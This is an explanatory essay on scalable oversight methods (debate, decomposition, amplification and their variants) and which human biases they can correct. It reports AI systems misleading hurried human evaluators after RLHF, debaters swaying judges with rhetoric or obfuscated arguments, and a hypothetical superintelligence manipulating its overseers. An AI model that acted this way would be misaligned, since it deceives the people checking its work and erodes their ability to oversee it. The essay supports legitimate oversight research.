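# Which human biases scalable oversight methods can and cannot correct

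## How oversight methods use human judgement, and where error enters

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people give reliable feedback on AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. The best-known are decomposition, debate and amplification. All of them rely on people's answers to questions, which can contain random errors or systematic ones that consistently lean in the same direction. How well a method can deal with an error depends largely on which kind it is and the step at which it enters.

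### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual process. People compare candidate responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these preferences to score responses. Developers then use the scores to train the language model, which shifts towards whatever scores well. They use a reward model because asking a person about every response would cost too much.

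*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether a response is correct, how a person rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Training raises the reward model's score. Correctness improves only as far as human ratings follow it, and raters in a hurry take shortcuts.

Wen and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had people check the output from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question or ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on programming, but correctness barely changed. In one of the two reading set-ups, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators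 accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. On programming, the same rate rose by 18.3 points.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, which would discourage a model from producing anything its raters do not understand.

Both failures get worse as the work gets harder to check. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. For tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that approval does not indicate correctness at all. They add that training on approval concentrates the remaining errors among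 those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Scalable oversight is one of the two remedies they discuss. It tries to produce a better reward for such tasks, for example by splitting them into parts that people can judge. (The other is to train on easier tasks and hope that the good behaviour carries over.)

### One question through three methods

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. A person who simply picks one may choose badly. Waiting to see how the chosen system turns out would give better data, but only after ten years.

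In decomposition, people split the question into smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. They then split these further. For example, they split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and split construction cost into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. They stop at leaf questions, which are small enough for a person to answer directly. Then, starting from the bottom, someone combines the answers at each level into an answer to the question above.

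Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), sets two AI systems against each other. Both see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, a person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. On the transit question, the system backing design A might object that B's budget leaves out a maintenance depot. Its opponent might reply that the depot appears on page 40, under land purchases, and the judge can check that page. A debate therefore follows a single path down the tree of considerations, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the deciding point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label rewards, with the judge's verdict replacing the rating the judge would otherwise have given to an answer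 in isolation.

Amplification puts decomposition inside a training loop. A person works on the transit question with several copies of an AI model, asks one copy to compare costs, reads the reply, asks another about capacity, and writes an answer after a fixed number of questions. A second model learns to imitate the person's part so that the procedure can run many times without them. The first model then learns to produce the whole team's answer on its own, which makes its copies slightly better assistants for the next round. In the first round, the copies answer at random, so the person is in effect working alone.

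Christiano and colleagues tested this loop on five toy computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A model trained this way learned to solve them almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. The result shows that the loop can run, but the experiment excluded human error by design because a hand-written program played the person's role.

### Four places where a person can err

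Error can first enter when answers are proposed. Someone has to produce the transit designs, answers or arguments to be judged, and if nobody thinks of a network of express buses, the judges cannot select one, however careful they are.

Error can enter next when the person chooses sub-questions. Someone who asks about construction cost and ridership but forgets the years of dug-up streets gets sound answers to an incomplete list of questions. In amplification the omission would also spread, because the model that imitates the person would learn to leave out the same questions.

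Errors can also enter at the leaf questions. If people underestimate how long a comparable tram line took to build, every level above builds on that mistake. Even small error rates matter, because each higher answer depends on several lower answers all being right. For this reason, the team working on problems one level deeper in the toy experiments was slightly less accurate than its assistants were on the level below.

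Finally, someone combines the sub-answers or judges between the candidates. Christiano and colleagues note that this requires both facts and value judgements, such as how to compare a shorter commute for some people with a lower fare for others, or which risks are worth taking. In training, this final decision becomes the reward.

The methods divide these jobs differently between people and machines.

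| Step | Plain rating | Decomposition by people | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing answers | AI | People | The two AI debaters | Person, with help from AI copies |
| Choosing sub-questions | No one | People | The debaters, by choosing what to dispute | Person, then a model that imitates the person |
| Answering leaf questions | No one | People | Judge, on the last disputed statement | Person at first, then AI copies that learned from the person |
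| Combining or judging | Rater | People | Judge | Person, then a model that imitates the person |

The second row shows the main difference between debate and amplification. In amplification, a person or a model imitating that person has to find the revealing question. In debate, an opponent has an incentive to find it, because finding it wins the debate. *AI safety via debate* argues that debate could therefore still work where no human could find good sub-questions. The paper also suggests that amplification could gain this advantage by training the questioner as an adversary.

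The bottom row can't be avoided in this way, because every method leaves the decision to a person or an imitation of one. Liu and colleagues tested how easily rhetoric sways that decision. They had AI systems write debates about detective stories with known culprits, and gave one side, sometimes the correct one and sometimes not, a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 judges, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge. The figure is therefore closer to the effect of selected devices than of average ones, though debaters in training would also select their devices.

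### Bias and noise

An effect like that one leans in a predictable direction. In statistics the lean is the *bias*: the difference between the average of people's judgements and the truth. *Noise* is the random scatter of judgements around their own average, and its usual measure is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

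The formula holds because each person's error is the average error plus that person's deviation from it. The deviations average to zero across people, so the cross term disappears when we square each error and average the results.

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and people who estimate it beforehand say 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The bias is −30 days, and the expected squared error of one estimate is 30² + 20² = 900 + 400 = 1,300. Averaging independent estimates divides the variance by the number of estimates, so with 25 estimates it falls from 400 to 16. The bias doesn't change, so the expected squared error is still 900 + 16 = 916.

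Averaging has removed 96% of the noise but less than a third of the total error. The typical miss, which is the square root of the total error, falls from about 36 days to about 30, and adding a thousand more estimators would not bring it below 30.

The division by 25 also requires the errors to be independent, meaning that knowing one person made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another person made it. If several people tend to go wrong on the same questions, their errors are shared, or correlated, and the variance of the average shrinks more slowly.

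Much like averaging, training on a large number of ratings can smooth out unsystematic errors, as Irving and colleagues remark in passing, but the model cannot detect a bias that the ratings share. Developers may not detect it either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, observes that human feedback methods assume that pooled judgements give a valid signal, and that most major RLHF papers do not report how far their raters agreed. Agreement figures would help only with noise, because raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when twenty-five people all estimate 70 days for a job that takes 100.

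Oversight methods therefore need different remedies for noise and bias. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the person at the leaves as giving a somewhat random answer to each question. A procedure can overcome this randomness by asking the same question enough times. If the person is systematically wrong, repetition doesn't help, and the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

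### Why direct answers go wrong

Bias is only one reason not to take people's direct answers at face value. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list four:

- Cognitive and ethical biases. Direct answers tend to reflect fast, intuitive judgement, and they carry leanings such as favouritism towards one's own group.
- Lack of domain knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may depend on details of both medicine and law.
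- Limited cognitive capacity. Some tasks need more computation than a person can manage, especially in a short time. Chess is one of their examples, and designing the best transit system is another.
- Correctness that is local to a community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount to return may depend on what that community expects, and whether an outsider can learn it from the players may depend on how the outsider words the question.

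Lack of knowledge or time differs from bias, although the results can look alike. The AISI agenda reasonably lists limited attention as a source of systematic error. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they tended to miss the faults that appear only on complicated inputs. Haste caused at least part of this systematic error. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues nonetheless count biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

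It is useful to separate a judge's ignorance from their bias because the remedies differ. Someone who calls a program correct for lack of time may well change the verdict after an hour with it, or after an assistant points to the input that breaks it. Oversight methods are designed to supply this kind of help, such as sub-answers, counterarguments or the relevant page of a text. A biased judge can have all of this and still reach a skewed verdict, because the bias lies in how the judge uses the material. So when people in an experiment do better with a debate or a decomposition, the method may have corrected their ignorance without reducing their biases.

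Researchers disagree about how much these methods can correct besides a judge's lack of knowledge. Some think competing arguments can correct a biased judge, provided the judge is good enough for debate to amplify their strengths rather than their faults. Others think redundancy, meaning many judgements that check one another, can produce a reliable result even when the individual judgements are unreliable. A third view is that splitting up questions, arguing over them and voting on them all fail to remove a bias that people share, so it ends up in the trained system whichever method the developers chose.

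## The view that competing arguments can correct a biased judge

The researchers who proposed debate expected people to be better at recognising a good argument than at coming up with one, though they did not expect judges to be free of bias. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving says that he is bad at gymnastics but can tell when someone else does a graceful flip. Many answers are harder to assess than a flip. A judge may accept a wrong answer until someone points out its flaw, and may also need to hear the reply to that objection before seeing who is right.

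An opponent has an incentive to supply these missing steps. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell restate this as the hypothesis that when both sides give the arguments a human finds most convincing, the winning answers are true and useful.

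The same incentive could lead debaters to expose the judge's own prejudices. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent around 5,000 résumés to employers with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American-sounding names. In a debate about whether to call a candidate back, one side could warn the judge that the name may be swaying them and point to the candidate's experience. Irving notes in the interview that in amplification, the people breaking down the question might all mean well and never think to ask whether they were being racist.

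Irving and Askell suggest running the résumé debate as an experiment. Nobody would need to know which candidates deserve a job, since most people agree that a candidate's name should not matter. However, the judges would know they were in a study, unlike the employers.

### How a dispute narrows to one point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) describes an AI system that submits a large software change. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends itself by tracing the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now decide by looking up the version number,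 without having read the rest of the code.

This leaves out nearly everything one could say about the code. An example about where to go on holiday shows more clearly why the result can be trusted. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither has mentioned beaches or the weather. But if Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it, so her losing on the passport is evidence that the objections she left out would probably fail too.

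The inference assumes that Alice is good at choosing her objections. It also requires her to stick to her answer, so she loses if she responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii. The debate has to continue until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure might have chosen Bali before hearing about the passport, or Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

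The narrowing is most exact in arithmetic. Suppose Alice says there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can add and can check whether one small number is prime, but won't check a thousand. Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range, and if the two counts add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Say she correctly gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, but gives 74 for the rest, where there are 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and they continue for about ten rounds until they reach a single number, such as 899, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it equals 29 × 31, and Bob wins. Each round halves the range, so a million numbers would need only about twenty rounds.

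### What the complexity analogy shows

Irving and colleagues generalise this example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If H has to answer questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer and H only checks it, the class grows to NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Now let Bob respond. Alice wins on question q if she can make a statement x that H accepts whatever Bob says in reply, y:

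∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each additional turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is playing perfectly in a version of Go that limits the number of turns.

The theorem proves little about real judges. It states that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a judge program under which the best play gives the right answer. We can't choose a person to fit a problem in this way, and a program that misjudged the final statement would pick the wrong winner. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and conclude more narrowly that a weak judge need not, in principle,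 limit what debate can achieve.

They are unsure how people would do in H's place. One of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether a certain "free functor" is unique, given three statements they agree on. Someone who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows, but the paper leaves open whether people are generally good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand. Many judgements also require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. This works if the considerations simply add up, but may not otherwise.

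### The judge as an amplifier

A further problem is *belief bias*, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether its logic holds. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias could reach unbiased verdicts, because revealing it helps the honest side win. A judge who welcomes statements that reinforce a prejudice could give worse verdicts than they would alone, because debaters would learn to supply such statements. If this comparison is right, debate may remove the faults of judges above some threshold of judging ability and magnify the faults of those below it.

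An experiment in *AI safety via debate* illustrates on a small scale how debate can amplify a judge's accuracy, although the judge was a program. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it got 59.4% of them right. Two other programs, which could see the whole image, then named one digit each, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. The classifier chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the program defending the false digit didn't have to name it in advance.

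The lies that still worked clustered around a few digits, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let the debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the written stroke. Under that rule, the honest program could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line. Debate had corrected most of the errors but left a systematic one where the honest side had no way to reply. However, this classifier mainly lacked information and had no convictions to give up, so its improvement is weak evidence of how debate would affect a prejudiced person.

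Liu and colleagues come closer with their detective debates, in which rhetorical devices swayed human judges even though an opponent was arguing the other side. But the researchers didn't change the opponent's speeches when they added a device, so no one pointed it out. The result shows that an opponent's presence alone doesn't protect a judge. It doesn't show whether a judge would discount jargon or a fallacy after hearing the opponent name it, as the amplifier model requires of a good judge.

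An opponent must also know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts in which a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions along the way.

Irving and Askell describe the threshold as "only intuition". They write that the region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They don't claim to know which side of the threshold most people are on. *AI safety via debate* adds that skilled debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's belief bias in any case, which helps if such a bias is easier to reduce than to increase. Much of the disagreement about debate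 is over whether it is easier to reduce, and the complexity theory doesn't settle that question.

### Superjudges

If most people fall below the threshold, developers could look for better judges. Irving and Askell take their model from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Their skill came from identifiable habits of thought and improved with practice and teamwork. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges" for debate.

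Researchers can identify good forecasters by waiting to see what happens. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so they would have to select superjudges using questions whose answers they already know, then trust that the skill carries over. Irving and Askell leave open whether it would. Expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might. They also warn that filtering for good judges could introduce new biases. One filter they mention, comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, would tend to favour people who share common prejudices.

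Superjudges would be scarce, so a model that predicts their verdicts would have to decide most debates in training. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving worries that predicting these verdicts might take human-level ability. Developers would then have to align the model of the judge before they could use it to align anything else. *AI safety via debate* also discusses simpler remedies. It cites evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge rather than belief, and suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know which questions people cannot judge reliably.

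### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is unbiased. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that they ran debates between people, many about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call such an argument an *obfuscated argument*.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides its possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges one at random, he will probably pick a true statement,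 and if he picks a false one, Alice can divide that range into ten smaller ones.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard and that Alice's failure to find any proves little. The physics arguments had no such obvious flaw. A debater builds one by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so an opponent can't find out by questioning them.

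An honest expert with a long argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because in both cases one side says that the argument is very probably sound and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If 1 step in 1,000 is false, a judge who never errs but checks only one random step will miss it 999 times out of 1,000, and a wiser or fairer judge would do no better. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false step.

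Obfuscation makes a judge's smaller errors more damaging. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf question to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules to deal with obfuscation. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now states how probable he thinks each sub-claim is, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one sub-claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Each round compares Bob's earlier estimate with what his new estimates imply, and the last round compares it with a human's answer. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's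 error if she named its direction correctly.

Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would pick the wrong sub-claim nine times out of ten and lose. Under the new rules, he says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the one. These estimates already imply that Alice's overall claim fails. To gain, she has to find a sub-claim on which he is badly wrong. Because she doesn't know which one is false either, she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

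Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general, on average across questions, with computing effort comparable to Alice's as long as she uses only a few sub-claims per round. (The first version of the proof contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

Bob can also use this tactic against an honest Alice. If she offers a correct mathematical proof with 100 steps, all of which have to hold, he can claim that one step is wrong and give each a 1% chance of being that step. He is only slightly wrong about each step but completely wrong about the conclusion. The rules therefore reliably reward honest arguments only if they are *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot greatly change the whole. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the method remains safe, but it rejects some true answers.

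*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later simplified the rules. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are wrong, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single wrong statement could overturn the result. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

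Bob's chance of ending on a false statement falls by a factor of about four with each level of the debate. With five levels, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would have a 95% chance of catching a lie. Checking every leaf question would take 9.5 billion judgements. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules that uses people only as a source of answers can do substantially better on the same arguments.

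It is unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the method (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, and Irving agreed. Barnes later added that the new rules don't solve her original examples, but that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

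It is also uncertain whether training would produce honest debaters. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models under prover-estimator rules and got degenerate strategies instead of honest ones. They blame a mismatch between the theory and the training method, but their model had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still influence the judge by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them.

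None of these proofs deals with a biased judge, because they all take the human's answer to a leaf question as the truth. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements, and Irving now also treats systematic human error as a distinct problem. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob may pick one of the 17 that don't support the claim and explain exactly what is wrong with it, but Alice still wins if the judge keeps a prejudice in favour of papers like that one.

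## The view that redundancy can make unreliable judgement reliable

Debate relies on one judge reaching the right verdict after an opposing debater shows them where to look. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who helped develop both debate and amplification, proposed a way for amplification to rely less on any single judgement. His proposal is similar to how engineers can build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail, by running each calculation three times and taking the majority result. In amplification, the parts are people and the AI copies that help them.

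### How errors multiply along a chain

Amplification needs this kind of correction because its results depend on many decisions. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the basic calculation. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time and a task requires ten decisions, any of which can ruin the result. The chance that all ten go well is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the task fails 9.6% of the time.

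Repeating the process makes this worse. In the next round, a new model learns to give the team's answers, including the bad ones, and ten copies of that model form a new team. Without correction, the new team fails 63% of the time, because its answer depends on a hundred of the original decisions. After a third round, the failure rate is above 99.99%. Each team can attempt harder tasks than the last but is less likely to complete them without a mistake.

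The toy experiments with amplification had left out human error. Christiano later funded a project to add it and see whether mistakes built up, but the researcher left the field after only some initial trials.

The problem is most serious for models that learn by imitation. If a model learns from rewards instead, and the person giving them fails at random 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano expects such a model to still learn to avoid very bad actions.

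### Three agents and a vote

Christiano calls his remedy *reliability amplification*. Three agents, which can be people or AI copies, discuss a question, and each then proposes an action. They then vote, and each agent can approve more than one proposal. The procedure picks the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

The failures he has in mind are rare and total. For example, he says that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In his model, each agent has a small probability, ε, of being an adversary, and otherwise tries to help, whatever the question.

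Suppose ε is 1% and the failures are independent. All three agents are then sound 97.03% of the time. The probability that at least two are bad, in which case they can outvote the third, is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

In the remaining 2.94% of cases, exactly one agent is bad, and the value of the method depends on how often the bad proposal is chosen. Picking one of the three proposals at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about 1%, no better than using a single agent. If the two good agents always recognise and reject the bad proposal, the total falls to 0.03%. If they only halve its chance of being chosen, to one in six, the total is about 0.5%.

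The whole gain therefore comes from the agents' ability to judge one another's proposals. Christiano hopes they only need to be somewhat better than chance at this, because repeating the procedure could turn a small advantage into a large one.

The timing of the votes also matters. In the ten-decision task, a perfect vote on every decision cuts the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3%. If three teams each made all ten decisions and voted only on the final results, the rate would fall only to 2.6%.

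### Why this is harder than repeating a calculation

Christiano gives three reasons why agents are harder to combine than computers. One is that all error-free runs of a calculation give the same answer, while a question like how to design a transit system has many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%.

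Redundancy is harder to use when a task has several steps. One agent may want to start with express buses and another with a tram line, because they have different networks in mind. Choosing a first step commits the group to the agent who knows the rest of that plan. If that agent fails later, the others can't carry on. Christiano concludes that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

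The agents also need roughly equal abilities. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted. Even if they rejected its proposal, it could tip the choice between their own two towards the one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

Finally, agents who must propose, criticise and vote within a fixed period have less time to think about the question itself. Running a calculation three times on a computer takes three times as much computation, but each run is as good as before. Christiano says it isn't clear whether anything can offset the agents' lost time.

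### The race between capability and reliability

Reliability amplification makes a team more reliable, but this lost time makes it less capable. Ordinary amplification, which Christiano also calls capability amplification, does the opposite. He hopes that alternating them will improve both reliability and capability.

In the best case, the good agents always outvote a bad one. If each agent starts with a 1% failure rate, a team that votes on each of ten decisions fails 0.3% of the time, and the next round lowers that to about 0.03%. But if the agents start at 5%, the team's failure rate rises to 7% and then 13%. The break-even point for ten decisions is about 3.5%, so even in the best case the agents must be fairly reliable at the start.

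Christiano thinks it more likely that voting would only divide the failure rate by some constant. Call this constant R, and let Δ be the capability that each round of voting costs. If a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ of capability, the combination makes progress when

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if amplification multiplies failures by ten and voting halves them, it takes about 3.3 rounds of voting to undo one round of amplification. The scheme then works only if each round of voting reduces capability by less than about 30% of what a round of amplification adds. Christiano considers this condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". In *Capability amplification* (2019), he described that half of the process as less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

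*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* is a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Christiano's replies. Christiano writes there that if someone convinced him reliability was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. He had also become pessimistic about one form of redundancy, which trains a system to act like a large group of predictors that check one another, and more hopeful about verifying a model or inspecting its workings. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, which limits how many extra voters a finished system could use.

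### Questions that mislead most of the voters

The arithmetic so far gives each agent the same 1% chance of failing on every question. A reader of Christiano's proposal objected in the comments that if an agent is very likely to fail on certain questions, voting makes the results on those questions worse. Suppose a question misleads each agent 70% of the time. Two or three of them then get it wrong with probability

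3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

The majority fails 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one agent. With eleven agents, it fails 92% of the time. Voting helps only when agents are more often right than wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem has the same condition, although *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) cites a version that requires only that the group's average meet it.

An agent's overall failure rate isn't enough to predict whether voting will nearly eliminate errors or add to them. Suppose one question in 70 misleads each agent 70% of the time, and the agents never fail on the others. Their average failure rate is again 1%, but a majority vote raises it to 1.12% instead of cutting it to 0.03%.

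Another reader asked whether the method depends on independent results, since combining three identical agents would achieve nothing. CeSIA suggests having three instances of the same language model diagnose a patient and taking the majority diagnosis. This would catch a mistake that the model makes on one run in a hundred, but not one that it makes every time, such as misreading a particular symptom.

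Christiano accepts that his scheme doesn't cover such cases. A sound agent in his model is one that behaves well on every question, so the model rules out questions that mislead most agents. He treats those questions as a separate problem, which he calls *security amplification*.

### Making the bad questions harder to reach

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Many inputs, including tricks and threats, can make people behave badly, and a model trained to imitate people or win their approval would inherit these weaknesses. Security amplification aims to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input with each round, so that after enough rounds nobody would find one in practice. It has to do this without first identifying the weaknesses.

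His suggested method, *meta-execution*, splits a question among many agents so that none of them sees all of it. His example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one agent might handle a single word and another might learn only that a sentence denies something, so the group understands the message although no agent reads the phrase. The agents would also vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the agents were likely to produce the phrase themselves, rather than just sending it.

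A similar approach might protect people from arguments that persuade them without good reason. One agent could check whether a conclusion follows from two premises while seeing only labels for all three. In principle this could reduce belief bias, because an agent who doesn't know the conclusion can't favour it for being familiar. Some arguments might stay persuasive at every level of abstraction, including when someone examines how they came to be persuaded. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument of this kind, and isn't sure there would be grounds for calling an argument unreasonable if it passed all these checks.

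Some judgements are intuitions that people can't break down any further. For these, Christiano suggests asking about many variants of the case, looking for reasons to distrust the intuition, and treating it as one piece of evidence among others. If the intuition still seems right after all this, he again doubts there are clear grounds for calling it a weakness.

That seems too generous for questions of fact. Varying the question would expose an intuition that depends on wording, but people who underestimate how long a job will take may do so for every variant. The actual duration then gives us a clear reason to call their intuition wrong.

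### What the method assumes about people

Security amplification requires that people are already fairly secure. Christiano thinks they are, in the sense that other people can't reliably exploit them. He accepts that the method would probably fail if random inputs often caused bad behaviour, or if a phrase as common as "one more" triggered it.

This seriously limits how well biases can be corrected, because many biases are more like the common phrase than the rare one. An ordinary question about a job is enough to make people underestimate how long it will take. Randomising the wording wouldn't help agents avoid such questions, because they have to answer them to do the task.

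The method also assumes that people can work from abstract descriptions of small parts at least as well as they can judge the whole directly. Christiano thinks experiments with people could settle this, and his own experiments with meta-execution in a programming project made him more optimistic. He later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

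Giving each agent less to look at may create new weaknesses. In *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his approach, Christiano awarded $3,000 to the commenter eric_langlois for an objection to security amplification. The commenter argued that a group flexible enough to answer general questions could probably carry out any computation. A malicious input could then make the group run a harmful program even if each agent handled its part properly. Another contributor, William Saunders, added that agents who see only fragments may find it harder to notice such an attack. Christiano also awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai, partly for pointing out that it may be hard to learn, in small pieces, how to help users while leaving them in control.

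Yudkowsky makes a related objection in the MIRI exchange. He imagines a system made up of many people of below-average intelligence, each working for one day, that ends up searching for whatever they approve of. He expects such a system to manipulate them, since people are "not secure systems". Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search without intending to. He proposes building the system so that no such search takes place, and he thinks the underlying disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts that avoid such a search.

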